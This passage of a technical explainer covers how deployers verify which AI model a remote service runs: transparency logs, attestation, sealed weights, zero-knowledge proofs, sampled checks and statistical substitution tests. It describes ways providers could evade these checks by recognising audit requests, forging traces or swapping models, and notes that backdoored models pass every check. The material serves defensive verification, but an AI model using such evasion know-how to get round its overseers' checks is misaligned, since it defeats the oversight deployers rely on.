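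The log hashes its entries in pairs, then hashes pairs of those hashes, and so on until a single hash, called the root, depends on every entry. To confirm that an entry is in a log of a million, a client needs only about 20 other hashes to recompute the root. Altering an old entry would change the root. The operator could still show different logs to different customers. It could also restart the log from an earlier point and drop the later entries, a risk that Microsoft acknowledges for its own signing log. Customers can detect either action by keeping their receipts for past entries and comparing them with the current log and with other customers' receipts.

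Tinfoil, a company that runs AI models in trusted execution environments, has automated most of this chain. According to Tinfoil's *Attestation Architecture*, each new release triggers an automatic build on GitHub, a site that hosts source code. The build produces the program and a signed record of the hashes customers should expect, and enters the record in a public log. Customers' software compares those hashes with the hardware's report before sending any data. A customer that doesn't repeat the build has to trust that GitHub carried it out honestly.

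### Trusting the compiler

If everyone uses the same compromised compiler, everyone gets the same compromised program, and the hashes match. Ken Thompson described an especially persistent version of this problem in 1984. A compiler is itself a program, and people usually compile each new version with the previous one. Thompson's altered compiler recognised two programs. When it compiled the program that checks passwords, it added a secret way in. When it compiled the clean source code of the compiler, it added both alterations to the new compiler. Thompson could then delete the altered source code. A reader would find nothing wrong in the source code of either program, yet every new compiler would pass the alterations on.

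A deployer who suspects compiler A, even though its source code looks clean, can expose this with an independently written compiler B.

1. The deployer uses B to compile A's source code. The resulting compiler, A1, differs from A as a file, because B translates code in its own way, but it should behave as A's source code specifies.
2. The deployer uses A1 to compile A's source code again, which gives A2.
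3. The deployer compares A2 with A. If A is an honest translation of its own source code, and its build is reproducible, the two files are identical.

If A contains an alteration that its source code lacks, A2 will differ from A unless B contains a matching alteration. That is unlikely when different people wrote the two compilers, but it is possible, as shown by the false Collatz proof that two independent checkers accepted.

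Attackers rarely need a method this subtle. Pattern Labs and Anthropic cite a 2016 security talk about tools for building secure enclaves. Users downloaded the tools from the vendor's website over an unencrypted connection, so an attacker with access to the network could have replaced the tools with malicious versions.

### Huawei's source code in Britain

Britain spent years trying to match source code to the software in its telephone networks. In 2010 Huawei, a Chinese maker of network equipment, opened a centre where inspectors could examine the source code of its products. The *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2019* records that the centre was in Banbury, Oxfordshire, and belonged to Huawei's British subsidiary. The Oversight Board reported on the centre's work to the UK's National Security Adviser.

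The inspectors could read the code, but they couldn't confirm that Huawei's equipment was running it. Tom's Hardware's *UK Report* points out that Huawei could have given the centre a clean version and installed one with a backdoor. Identical equipment could also run different builds in different parts of a network, so the inspectors had no single program to compare with the source code. Capacity Media's *UK security report identifies Huawei shortcomings in network systems* quotes the aim that the centre should "routinely show equivalence" between the installed program and one built from the source code it held. Huawei would have had to make its builds repeatable for the centre to do this. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre also found that Huawei had too little control over security-critical software from other companies.

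In March 2019 the board reported "serious and systematic defects" in Huawei's software engineering and security. According to Skadden's *UK Government Issues Report on Huawei* (2019), the report did not attribute these defects to interference by the Chinese state. Inspectors can therefore find it hard to tell a disorganised supplier from a dishonest one. Even if Huawei had installed exactly the code it showed the inspectors, it could not have proved this, so it would have gained little extra trust by being honest.

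Converge Digest reports that the board's next annual report described a flaw of "national significance" in installed equipment. The board had seen nothing to give it confidence that Huawei would complete its plan to fix the underlying defects. A year later, the HCSEC Oversight Board (2021) reported progress on matching programs to source code, which helps inspectors tell which code is running, but "no overall improvement" towards the engineering and security quality that the National Cyber Security Centre expected.

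### How attestation works

A deployer that uses a model over the internet cannot open up the developer's servers, so it has to ask them what they have loaded. A dishonest server could simply reply with the hash of an honest program. Attestation gives the job of answering to a part of the processor that the server's operator cannot easily control. The chip maker puts a secret signing key in each processor and issues a certificate that lets anyone check the signatures. The exchange then goes like this:

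1. As the server starts, the hardware hashes each piece of software before running it and combines the hash with the result so far: *M*ₙₑᵥᵥ = *H*(*M*ₒₗ𝒹 ‖ *H*(piece)). Here *H* is the hash function and ‖ means joining two strings. The final value, called the measurement, changes if anyone alters, omits or reorders a piece.
2. The program in the protected environment creates a public key and a secret key. Anyone can use the public key to encrypt a message, but only this program can decrypt it.
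3. The client, in this case the deployer's software, sends a new random number.
4. The hardware signs a statement that contains the measurement, the random number and the program's public key.
5. The client checks the signature against the chip maker's certificate, the measurement against the published hash, and the random number against the one it sent.
6. If all three checks succeed, the client encrypts its data with the public key in the statement and sends it.

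The three checks in step 5 come from *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026). The signature rules out a software imitation of the hardware, the measurement rules out a different program, and the random number stops the operator from replaying a statement it recorded before changing the program. The statement must also include the public key. Otherwise, a dishonest operator could forward a genuine statement from a machine running the inspected program and then collect the data on a different machine.

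MIRI's *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* points out that a zero-knowledge proof could also guarantee which model produced an output, but would slow the model by several orders of magnitude. Recent trusted execution environments, by contrast, can run unmodified software.

A deployer has to check whether the measurement covers the weights. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend a general-purpose loader, a small program that decrypts and runs whichever model it receives. Because the loader isn't specific to any model, it rarely has to change, and its measurement would stay the same if the developer swapped the model for a cheaper one. A deployer worried about an undisclosed swap needs the signed statement to include a hash of the weights too. Bicakci's design, for public agencies that use AI to help assess grant applications, includes both the model and the scoring rules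 in the measurement.

### What Apple, Anthropic and Microsoft make available

Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* and Microsoft's *Azure AI Confidential Inferencing* each describe a system of this kind in some detail. All three systems are designed mainly to protect users' data, and Anthropic's also protects the model weights.

| | Apple | Anthropic | Microsoft |
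|---|---|---|---|
| Stage | In use | Early research | Preview |
| What outsiders can inspect | A log of every production version, the compiled software and some source code | A description of the design | A log of software hashes and key-release rules, plus source code where possible |
| What checks the measurement | The user's device | A key server | A key server, which gives customers evidence to check |
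| What customers must trust | Apple's chips and unpublished source code | Anthropic's code reviewers and computing suppliers | AMD's and NVIDIA's chips, and secret code for some OpenAI models |

Apple's service handles AI requests that are too demanding for an iPhone or Mac. A user's device encrypts each request so that only servers whose software measurement has been logged can read it. Staff cannot log in to these servers remotely, and they cannot load extra software onto a running server. Apple may take up to 90 days after logging a version to publish the compiled software. During that time, devices may trust a version that no outsider has examined, but Apple cannot remove the log entry without leaving evidence.

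*Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute* (Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues, 2026) independently tested some of these claims. Because Apple's builds are not reproducible, the researchers had to reverse-engineer the programs on Apple's devices. The programs used the published protocol, but the servers did not always behave as the researchers expected from Apple's documents and source code.

Each device holds a long-lived token showing that it may use the service, and a supply of one-time tokens. The published source code checks the signature on the long-lived token, but the live service still accepted the token after the researchers overwrote its signature with zeros. The one-time tokens worked between two and five times. Apple's documentation describes a check that the two kinds of token belong together, but the service accepted tokens of the two kinds from different Macs.

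An attacker would still need a valid one-time token to exploit these faults, and they weaken Apple's defences against abuse more than they weaken its users' privacy. But anyone who had read the source code would have concluded that the server checks the signature. Dittmar and colleagues think the check exists but isn't active. If they are right, Apple could be running exactly the program it published, with one setting that makes it behave differently from what a reader would expect.

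In Anthropic's design, only the small loader handles decrypted weights, and it accepts only programs that Anthropic's build system has signed after several engineers have reviewed them. The rest of the software that runs the model stays outside the protected environment, where Anthropic can change it often without endangering the weights. This makes the trusted part much easier to review, or even prove correct, than a whole serving stack. But the loader's measurement would not reveal a change to a filter or setting outside the loader. The deployer must also rely on the key server's decision about which measurements to trust. Anthropic is considering letting other parties check the trusted code and run their own key servers. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* gives about a 70% chance that both OpenAI and Anthropic will launch services of this general type by mid-2027.

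Microsoft's design lets the company update the service at any time, provided it logs the update first. Microsoft considers it impractical to wait for every customer to review an urgent security fix. It wants outsiders to be able to trace the running programs back to source code, but some OpenAI models run on code that stays secret. For these, Microsoft may instead show that the code runs in a sandbox with limited access to the network and disk, which leaves it few ways to leak data. This can support a promise about privacy, but outsiders still can't check what the code does to the answers. In *Attested, Transparent, Sovereign*, Russinovich (2026) still listed the service as a preview, for OpenAI's speech-recognition model Whisper.

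The deployer that wants nobody to store its prompts also needs to know which parts of a service lie outside the protected environment. Microsoft warns that these can include gateways, logs and caches, and that attesting the graphics processor does not show how they handle a request.

### Proving to the developer that the weights stay sealed

Attestation can also reassure the developer. Some deployers want to run a model on their own premises, but if the developer sends them ordinary weights, they could keep or alter the copy, or it could be stolen from them. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe an alternative.

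1. The developer encrypts the weights and sends them to the deployer, for whom they are useless without the key.
2. The deployer's machine starts the agreed loader in a protected environment, and the hardware attests to it.
3. The developer's key server checks the attestation, then encrypts the key to the weights so that only that loader can read it.
4. The loader decrypts the weights in protected memory, where even the deployer's administrators cannot read them.

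Both sides need to inspect the loader, the developer to check that it won't leak the weights and the deployer to check that it won't leak prompts or answers. Pattern Labs and Anthropic therefore want every party to be able to audit its source code. Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* likewise calls for attestation in both directions. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* sets out what each party should hold. For example, the company that builds the application around the model should have neither the model provider's keys nor the unencrypted weights.

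The loader could also keep safeguards switched on. Anthropic suggests that the loader might run the model only if a safety classifier, a separate model that screens for misuse, has supplied a signature. A deployer that switched off the classifier would then get no answers. If the deployer altered the loader to skip the check, the measurement would change and the key server would not release the key. However, the classifier can still miss a harmful request, and the loader cannot control what happens to an answer after it leaves the system.

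The seal is only as strong as the rules for releasing the key. If the developer keeps the key in a cloud provider's key service, an intruder who takes over the developer's administrator account there can edit the rules and decrypt the weights. The developer can avoid this by running its own key server, but then has to secure that server and its connection to the deployer. For models whose theft would be most dangerous, a report by the research organisation RAND calls for a key that the protected environment generates itself and never releases.

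A sealed copy does less than an open-weight model to protect the deployer from withdrawal. If the loader has to get the key from the developer's server each time it starts, the developer can end the service by withholding the key. Having an independent party run the key server, under a contract to release the key as long as the deployer keeps to its terms, would reduce this risk.

### What attestation leaves to trust

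Anyone who obtains a processor's signing key can produce a valid statement that a machine is running any program they like. Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues list physical attacks, serious flaws in the chip's built-in software and rogue certificates among the ways such forgery could happen. Clients can reduce the risk by accepting only processors in known data centres and rejecting versions of the built-in software with known defects, but they still have to trust the chip maker.

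This is a bigger weakness when the chip maker is also the company making the promise. In Apple's own data centres, Apple designs the chips, writes the software and runs the service, so a user who suspects Apple of lying receives evidence signed by Apple's own hardware. Apple partly makes up for this by having an outside observer monitor how it checks new servers. An outside auditor also examined its controls over preparing servers for use between May 2025 and April 2026, and Apple (2026) published the report.

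Apple extended the service to Google's data centres in June 2026, using Intel processors, NVIDIA graphics processors and Google's Titan security chip. According to Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, any component that could leak users' data if compromised must have attestation from at least two independent vendors. A single dishonest or compromised chip maker should therefore be unable to fool a user's device alone. Apple also keeps a tamper-evident record of the Google hardware in the service, and planned to phase in the full protections over the summer. Patil and Lagar-Cavilla (2026), in *Powering the next era of Confidential AI*, add that Apple and Google developed open-source host software, which outsiders can inspect.

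In autumn 2025, academic researchers published three physical attacks, Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail, on the protected environments in Intel and AMD server processors. Between them, the attacks exposed protected data and extracted signing keys that an attacker could use to pass off an unprotected machine as a protected one. Intel and AMD replied that their products are not meant to stop physical attacks of this kind.

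These attacks matter most when the party under suspicion physically controls the machine. A deployer that rents protected servers from a large cloud company has to worry about that company's staff and anyone who breaks in. A developer that sends sealed weights to a deployer's building relies on hardware held by the party it wants to constrain. Apple plans for physical attacks by photographing components in detail before it seals each server, and by hiding users' identities so that an attacker with one compromised server cannot steer a chosen person's requests to it. Hiding identities would not protect a developer's weights, because every machine that runs the model holds them.

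Even with perfect hardware, attestation only identifies the software. As Bicakci puts it, "Remote attestation does not certify that the model made a good decision." A model with a backdoor can pass every check if the developer published that model's hash.

According to Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, a user who trusted nobody would have to download all the source code and build tools, review them, rebuild the program and compare hashes. They call this impossible in practice, because critical flaws can survive years of expert review and cloud services often change every week. They propose instead that a few organisations audit the logged versions on everyone's behalf. These organisations could do so at any time and would have permanent evidence of who signed what. This raises the chance of catching a dishonest developer, but an audit may come only after a bad version has handled the deployer's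 data.

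## Checking a remote model by cryptographic proof or by its outputs

Most deployers send requests to their model over the internet and have no access to the machine that runs it. The provider that runs the model may be its developer or a company that hosts other developers' open-weight models, and it can save money by secretly doing less than it promised. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) lists the likely shortcuts. A provider might send some requests to a smaller model when its servers are busy, store the weights with fewer digits, skip some of the model's layers, ignore the start of a long conversation, or reuse its answer to a similar request. A deployer that trusts the chip maker can detect many of these shortcuts through attestation. One that doesn't can ask for a mathematical proof, have someone else repeat the work, or check the answers for signs of a different model.

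### Committing to secret weights

A developer can keep its weights secret and still bind itself to them by publishing a cryptographic commitment. In the simplest version, the developer joins the weights to a long random number, hashes the result and publishes the hash. It cannot later find different weights that give the same hash. The random number prevents others from using the hash to test guesses about the weights. Without it, anyone who suspected that a "new" model was a copy of a well-known open-weight one could hash that model and compare.

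Many proof systems need to reveal the committed weights a few at a time. They hash the weights in pieces, combine the hashes in a tree, as the public log of software versions does with its entries, and publish only the root hash. The provider can then reveal one of 70 billion weights, along with 37 hashes that show its position in the model, and keep the rest secret.

A commitment shows that the provider has fixed a set of weights, but not which set. If the weights are public, the deployer can compute the commitment from the published file and compare the two. If they are secret, the deployer needs an auditor who has examined the model to confirm that the commitment matches it. Without that check, a provider could commit to its cheapest model from the start and truthfully prove that every answer came from it.

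### Proving which weights produced an answer

A model mostly multiplies tables of numbers, and checking a multiplication is much easier than doing one. Suppose the weights are a table with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), the input is a table with rows (5, 6) and (7, 8), and the provider claims that their product has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). The checker picks two random numbers, say 1 and 10. In both the input and the claimed product, the checker multiplies the first column by 1 and the second by 10, then adds the two columns together.

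- The input becomes 5 + 60 = 65 and 7 + 80 = 87. Multiplying the weights by this column gives 65 + 174 = 239 and 195 + 348 = 543.
- The claimed product becomes 19 + 220 = 239 and 43 + 500 = 543, which matches.

If the provider had written 51 instead of 50, the last number would have been 553. Fully multiplying two tables with 4,096 rows and columns takes about 69 billion multiplications of individual numbers, and the check takes about 50 million. But the provider has to commit to its answer before it learns the random numbers. If it knew them beforehand, it could change 50 to 51 and 43 to 33, and the two errors would cancel.

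A zero-knowledge proof extends this idea to a whole run of the model, without showing the deployer the weights.

1. The provider runs the model, records every intermediate number and commits to the record.
2. It hashes the commitments, the request and the answer to get its random numbers. Any change to the record would change these numbers, so the provider cannot plan errors that cancel.
3. It treats the record as a set of polynomials and reports their values at the random points. Two different polynomials of degree *d* agree at no more than *d* points, so a false record almost certainly fails.
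4. It masks what it reports with further random numbers, so the deployer learns nothing about the weights.

The random points come from a very large range. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes a recent proof system in which a false proof has about a one in 10³¹ chance of passing on each attempt.

The program that checks the proof still has to be correct. Proof systems use arithmetic that wraps around at a very large number, as hours do on a clock, so a forger can try to change a result by exactly that number without being detected. Solberg therefore proves limits on the size of every number. When Solberg removed one of these limits as a test, a forged proof passed.

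### How fast the proofs are now

In 2024 the leading proof system for language models, zkLLM, could handle models with up to 13 billion weights and took up to 15 minutes per proof. Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues ran it on a 7-billion-weight model in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), and it took 388 seconds. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* introduced a much faster system, FlashProve, on 2 November 2026. Solberg published Sable the same month and compared it with FlashProve.

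| | zkLLM | Sable | FlashProve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Llama-2-7B | Qwen2.5-32B | Llama 4 Maverick |
| Weights | 7 billion | 32 billion | 401 billion |
| Proving time on one graphics processor | 388 seconds for one inference | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens | About 9 seconds per 1,024 tokens, in batches of 24 |
| Proof size | 183 kB | 141 MB | 18.8 MB |
| Hides the weights | Yes | No | Yes |

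The processors differ, so the times are only roughly comparable. Llama 4 Maverick also uses only about 16 billion of its weights for each token, half as many as the smaller Qwen model uses. Published speeds still seem broadly reliable. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) reran one reported test on a much smaller model (0.27 billion weights) and reached 89% of the stated speed.

Proving a model's output still takes far more computation than producing it. Sable takes 41 to 50 times as long to prove a run as to compute it. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) puts FlashProve's overhead at 70 to 95 times. At public prices, a Sable proof for a 4,096-token request costs 6.4 cents, which is too expensive for every message but affordable for occasional checks. Proving can also run in parallel. *NanoZK* (2026) proves each layer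 of a model separately, and each layer's proof is about 7 kB for models the size of GPT-2, a small model from 2019.

FlashProve handles the largest model in the table, but its claim is the narrowest. By default, its proof shows only that a single token was the model's top choice after the preceding text. An optional setting covers every token of a stored reply, but by a looser standard. FlashProve does not check random sampling, in which a model sometimes picks a less likely token, and a reply that the provider has cut short still passes as complete. Sable covers the whole reply, including the random choices and the point where the model stopped.

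Sable's weakness is that each proof leaks a little about the weights. Solberg calculates that about 19,000 proofs would reveal them completely. Sable therefore suits open-weight models, where a deployer's main worry is the hosting company. FlashProve hides the weights, but each commitment is good for at most 688,127 batches, or about 16.5 million requests at 24 per batch.

A proof about the weights may also leave out other parts of the system. If a provider secretly adds an instruction before the deployer's request, the committed weights still produce the answer, so the proof still holds. Song's design closes this gap by having the provider commit to the hidden prompts and the sampling rule as well as the weights.

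### The price of exact arithmetic

A proof requires each step to have only one correct result, but rounding can make honest runs of the same model differ, as it does in training. Solberg and Anthropic therefore replace the model with a version that uses only whole numbers and fixed rounding rules, and the provider has to serve that version to customers.

The whole-number version is slightly worse. On Qwen2.5-32B, its top-ranked token matched the original model's at 86.3% of positions, and its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, was 8.3% higher. A common 8-bit compression of the same model raised perplexity by only 0.7%. On two newer Qwen models, scores on standard tests of knowledge and arithmetic fell by 1.4 to 1.7 percentage points. FlashProve's version differed from its original at 6.8% of positions in one set of texts and 9.4% in another. A deployer should run its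 acceptance tests on the version that the provider can prove, because that is the version its users will get.

Song considers whole-number versions of models a poor basis for commercial services because they differ from the models that providers run. Song's alternative leaves the service unchanged. The provider records its calculations as it answers, commits to them, and later proves that a random sample of steps was correct to within ordinary rounding error.

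The sample has to be large because a dishonest provider can retry. The random choices come from hashing the commitment, so the provider can alter the commitment slightly and hash again until the sample misses the bad steps. If half the steps are bad, a sample of 105 misses all of them with probability 2⁻¹⁰⁵. Even after 2⁶⁴ attempts, the provider's chance of success is about 2⁻⁴¹. Song's system takes 105 samples from each of three groups of steps, 315 in all.

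These 315 samples guarantee only that less than half of the work is bad, so a provider could skip just under half the computation in every answer and still pass. Lowering the limit to a tenth takes 2,073 samples and about 6.6 times as much proving. Song argues that realistic shortcuts, such as switching the whole request to a cheaper model, corrupt nearly every step and so exceed even the one-half limit.

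Allowing for rounding error also lets a provider cheat to some extent, because a model answering a long request gives very little weight to most of the earlier words. Song estimates that a provider that knew in advance which words to ignore could skip 34% to 55% of the computation on requests of 16,000 to 32,000 tokens and stay within rounding error. This is an upper bound, since no real provider has that knowledge.

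Song's system is also at an early stage. Proving an answer from a model with 0.6 billion weights took 450 seconds, and Song has not yet proved that this faster version keeps the weights secret. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) applied sampled proofs to a much larger model, Llama-2-70B, but ran that test only once.

### Following one path through the network

Anchuri and colleagues give up much more certainty for speed. In their protocol, the deployer directly checks a few of the model's calculations instead of relying on computationally intensive cryptography.

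1. A trusted party publishes a commitment to the model's weights when training ends.
2. For each request, the provider sends its answer and a commitment to the trace, the full list of intermediate values in the network.
3. The deployer sends a random number, which selects a path through the network from one output value back to the input.
4. The provider reveals the values on the path, together with all the values and weights that feed into them.
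5. The deployer recalculates each value on the path. If the network computes *a* = *φ*(*w*₁*b*₁ + *w*₂*b*₂ + …), where *φ* is a fixed function, the deployer puts in the revealed weights *w* and earlier values *b* and checks that it gets *a*.

On Llama-2-7B, committing to the trace took 5.8 milliseconds, compared with 388.3 seconds for a zkLLM proof on the same computer. Checking took 12 milliseconds instead of 2.36 seconds. The proof was larger, at about 3.4 MB compared with 183 kB. Around half of it consists of weights from the model and the hashes that authenticate them, so the protocol in its current form doesn't suit a developer who wants to keep the weights secret.

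The protocol is fast because it proves much less. Its formal guarantee covers a provider that runs a different model and honestly reports that model's trace. It also assumes that models whose answers differ substantially will have visibly different traces. Anchuri and colleagues tested this assumption on Llama-2-7B and its chat version, using 25 short texts, and could tell the two apart on every path they tried. But the test involved only one pair of models, and the guarantee does not cover a lightly compressed copy whose answers are nearly the same, which is one of the most tempting substitutes.

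A cleverer provider could use a cheap model for the answer and forge a trace to match. Anchuri and colleagues tried to forge one by repeatedly adjusting the values, and checked about 3.5 million paths. The closest forgery was off by 0.373, while an honest trace would be off by roughly zero. In another attack, they swapped the model's most and least likely next tokens and then adjusted the trace, which reduced the error to 0.031. That error is still easy to detect, but it is less than a tenth of the earlier one, and a more determined attacker might reduce it further.

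If a provider forges one value in a layer of *N* values, a random path has only a 1/*N* chance of passing through it. In a layer of 4,096 values, the deployer would need about 12,300 paths for a 95% chance of hitting the forged value. The proofs are 3.4 MB each, so sending them separately would take about 42 GB, three times the size of the model.

### Two providers and a referee

A deployer that can buy the same model from two providers can use refereed delegation, in which both run the same request on the same committed weights. If their answers match, the deployer accepts the result. If not, a referee finds the first step where they disagree and recalculates only that step.

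Suppose the run has 16 steps. The referee asks both providers for their results at step 8, and they agree. They disagree at step 12, agree at step 10 and disagree at step 11, so the error is in step 11. The referee carries out that step from the agreed result of step 10 and rejects whichever provider got it wrong. Each question halves the number of steps left to search, so a run of a billion steps takes about 30 questions.

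In the version by Anchuri and colleagues, each provider attaches to every result a hash of all its earlier results. If the two providers agree at step 10, they must also have agreed at every earlier step, so the referee never has to go back. Anchuri and colleagues prove that the procedure always accepts the correct answer if at least one provider is honest.

That condition is easy to meet for a popular open-weight model with dozens of independent hosts. It fails if both providers run the same faulty software or secretly belong to the same company. Song points out that when only the developer runs a model, there is no second provider to query. The providers must also do the arithmetic in exactly the same way, since a difference in rounding would look like an error and the referee might reject an honest provider.

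### Repeating the calculation despite rounding

If the deployer or its auditor has a copy of the weights, it can rerun a sample of requests and compare the outputs. They won't match exactly, so the checker has to distinguish rounding differences from cheating.

*TOPLOC* (2025) has the provider store a 258-byte fingerprint of the model's intermediate values for every 32 tokens, which a checker compares with its own run of the model. In its tests, the method detected every change of model, prompt or number format and raised no false alarms, even across different types of graphics processor. *TensorCommitments* (2026) reports that committing to such values adds less than 1% to the work of running the model.

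DiFR, a method from 2025, compares the text itself and requires the provider to use an agreed source of random numbers. Suppose the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.600 and "no" the rest, and answers "yes" whenever the next agreed random number is below 0.600. Rounding might give the checker 0.599 instead. The two runs would then disagree only if the random number fell between 0.599 and 0.600, which happens once in a thousand draws. A substitute model that gives "yes" a probability of 0.45 would disagree 15% of the time, and over a few hundred tokens that is obviously more than rounding would cause.

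Song notes that methods like these require the checker to have the weights, the full text of the request and the random numbers. A customer of a closed model doesn't have the weights and often can't see the provider's hidden instructions, though an auditor might have access to both.

Rounding can also be made repeatable. The same processor running the same software on the same batch of requests gives the same result every time. Results change when, for example, the server groups a request with different ones and so adds the numbers in a different order. A checker that knows the processor, the software and the batch can therefore reproduce an honest provider's answer bit for bit, even on a different kind of chip if it imitates every rounding step. Alternatively, a provider can serve a model that computes in whole numbers, such as Solberg's, which gives the same answer whatever else is in the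 batch. Solberg's model writes text as fast as a standard 8-bit model when it handles one request at a time, but 21% more slowly with 32 at once.

### Judging a service by its answers

A deployer that gets no cooperation from the provider can still compare answers statistically. In *Model Equality Testing* (2024), Gao, Liang and Guestrin collected several answers to each of many prompts from commercial services, and did the same with Meta's published Llama weights to get reference answers. If a service runs the genuine model, its answers should resemble the reference answers as much as the reference answers resemble one another. Of 31 services, 11 failed this test. Compressed weights or a software error would also change the answers, so failing doesn't prove that a company was cheating.

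*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai et al., 2025) examines how a provider might evade such tests. The provider could compress the model only slightly, substitute another model for a random share of requests, or recognise benchmark questions and answer those properly. The paper also notes that a busy provider may reroute requests without meaning to deceive, although the customer still doesn't get the model it paid for.

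*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) addresses some of these tricks with a test that needs only one answer per prompt from the service. The deployer generates, for example, 99 answers to a prompt on its own copy of the model, adds the service's answer, and ranks all 100 by some score. If the service runs the same model, its answer is equally likely to land in any position, so its positions over many prompts should be spread evenly. A cluster near the top or bottom suggests a different model.

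The harder problem is that honest services also differ in hardware, number formats and settings, so a sensitive test can wrongly flag all of them. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) first adjusts for the overall randomness of a service's answers, then counts how many remain very unlikely under the reference model and compares that count with those from a range of legitimate set-ups. The test met its target for false alarms on all 26 honest services tried. When a provider substituted another model for 10% of requests, the test needed only a few hundred requests to detect it, at a cost of a few cents. This is an advance, since Song, citing the earlier work, still describes low rates of substitution as undetectable from the text alone.

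All these tests need a trusted copy of the model for comparison. For a closed model, the deployer can at best save some answers from the day it approved the service and compare later answers with those. This comparison can reveal a change, but it can't show that the model was the advertised one to begin with.

### How many checks are enough?

Suppose a provider sends 5% of requests to a substitute model, and a check on one of those requests detects the substitution 80% of the time. A check on a randomly chosen request then detects a substitution with probability 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.04. The chance that at least one of *n* independent checks does so is 1 − 0.96ⁿ, which reaches 95% at *n* = 74.

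Fewer checks may be enough to deter cheating. In the earlier example of a developer with a $10 million contract to lose, the promise was believable if the chance of discovery was above 20%. Six checks give a 22% chance. With full proofs, which expose practically every substitution, 59 checks give a 95% chance and cost less than $4 in total at Solberg's price.

False alarms are a bigger problem than one would expect from these numbers. If each check has a 1% chance of wrongly flagging an honest provider, 74 checks have a 52% chance of producing at least one false alarm. To keep that chance at 5%, the false alarm rate for each check must be below 1 in 1,400. Mei and colleagues avoid this problem by pooling many answers before reaching a verdict.

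The calculation also assumes that the provider can't tell a check from a normal request. A provider that recognises a check can answer it with the genuine model. If it recognises nine checks in ten, each check has a 0.004 probability of catching it, and 74 checks catch it only 26% of the time. The deployer would then need 748 checks to get back to 95%, and no number would be enough if the provider recognised them all.

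Providers can often easily recognise a check. An auditor may send well-known benchmark questions, repeat one prompt dozens of times or use an account that the provider knows. The rank-based test is harder to recognise because it doesn't require repeated prompts and uses prompts that look like ordinary traffic.

A stronger defence is to choose the checks afterwards. The provider commits to its calculations for every request as it answers, and the deployer then picks at random which of its users' real requests to check, by which time the provider can no longer switch models. If the provider has to prove the whole reply, the text of the reply can serve as the commitment, because the provider cannot prove that the committed weights produced text they didn't produce. The deployer must also treat a missing proof as a failed check, or a dishonest provider will report a technical fault whenever a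 request it answered with a different model is picked.

### Valid proofs from a bad model

None of these methods shows whether the committed model is good. Baker and colleagues distinguish checking that a model's outputs "were generated as claimed" from checking that the model has the properties it is supposed to have.

Cryptographic proof can be combined with output tests. South, Camuto and colleagues (2024) proposed that a developer run its committed weights on a set of test questions and publish a zero-knowledge proof of the score. If the same commitment appears in the proofs of everyday answers, a deployer knows that it is using the model that was tested. But the developer may have trained the model on the test questions, and the score is weak evidence of behaviour that the questions don't cover. As with attestation, a model whose committed weights already contain a backdoor would pass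 every check.

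## Who may look: publication, restricted inspection and escrow

Attestation and proofs can show that an answer came from a particular model, but somebody still has to examine that model to learn whether it is trustworthy. If the developer lets everyone examine it, rivals and attackers see as much as honest customers do, but if only one inspector may look, customers have to trust that inspector.

### Why developers withhold code and weights

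Many developers fear that disclosing their code would let others copy it. Mark Perlin gave this reason for keeping TrueAllele's code from defence lawyers. When Elon Musk was preparing to publish Twitter's ranking code, Fortune (2023) doubted that he would let people copy the service. Copying is an even greater risk for weights than for code, because a rival can run a copied model without understanding how it works.

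Fortune also reported that large technology companies had long given the risk of people gaming their systems as their main reason for secrecy. A spammer who knows how a feed scores posts can write posts that score well. Someone with a copy of a developer's misuse filter could test a million rewordings of a forbidden request on their own computer, then send only one that gets through. Published code also helps attackers find security flaws, and published weights let anyone train away a model's refusals.

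These are good reasons to keep the material from rivals, spammers and attackers, but much weaker reasons to keep it from an inspector who has signed a confidentiality agreement and works on the developer's premises. *Frontier AI Auditing* argues for this kind of inspection on the grounds that many details relevant to safety are legitimately confidential and take an expert to interpret.

### When silence is bad news

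In separate 1981 papers, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom argued that buyers should assume the worst of a seller who stays silent. Suppose AI systems are worth anything from 0 to 100 to a deployer, with every value equally likely, and each developer can prove its own system's value at no cost. If every developer stayed silent, deployers would pay 50, the average. Any developer whose system is worth more than 50 would therefore do better by proving its value. The remaining systems would then be worth 25 on average, so developers with systems worth more than 25 would prove their value too. This continues until only the developer of the worst system has nothing to gain by doing so.

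The argument weakens if disclosure is costly. Suppose disclosing costs a developer 20 because rivals copy what they see. A developer whose system is worth 40 would be left with 20 after disclosing, which is the average value of systems worth between 0 and 40. Every developer whose system is worth less than 40 therefore stays silent. If disclosure costs 50 or more, no developer gains by disclosing, and deployers learn nothing from silence. Disclosing the weights of a leading model could easily cost that much.

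The argument also weakens if some developers have nothing to disclose or aren't free to disclose what they have. One may never have tested its model for backdoors, and another may have promised a data supplier to keep its training data secret. If a fifth of developers are in this position, regardless of the quality of their systems, and deployers can't tell which ones, other developers with systems worth less than about 31 can hide among them. Buyers also tend to be too trusting. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) reports a laboratory experiment in which people were not sceptical enough about information others withheld.

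Finally, the argument assumes that disclosures are true. If a developer can publish one program and run another, it can make a bad system look good.

A deployer should be more suspicious of a developer that refuses restricted inspection, such as a confidential test, than of one that refuses to publish its weights, because restricted inspection costs the developer less. If a confidential test costs 5 instead of 50, only developers with systems worth less than 10 have a reason to refuse it.

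### Four arrangements

A developer can publish its material, show it to an inspector it chooses, or give a regulator access. It can also use escrow, in which a third party holds the material and releases it if agreed events occur.

| Arrangement | Who learns what | Who is bound | Main costs |
|---|---|---|---|
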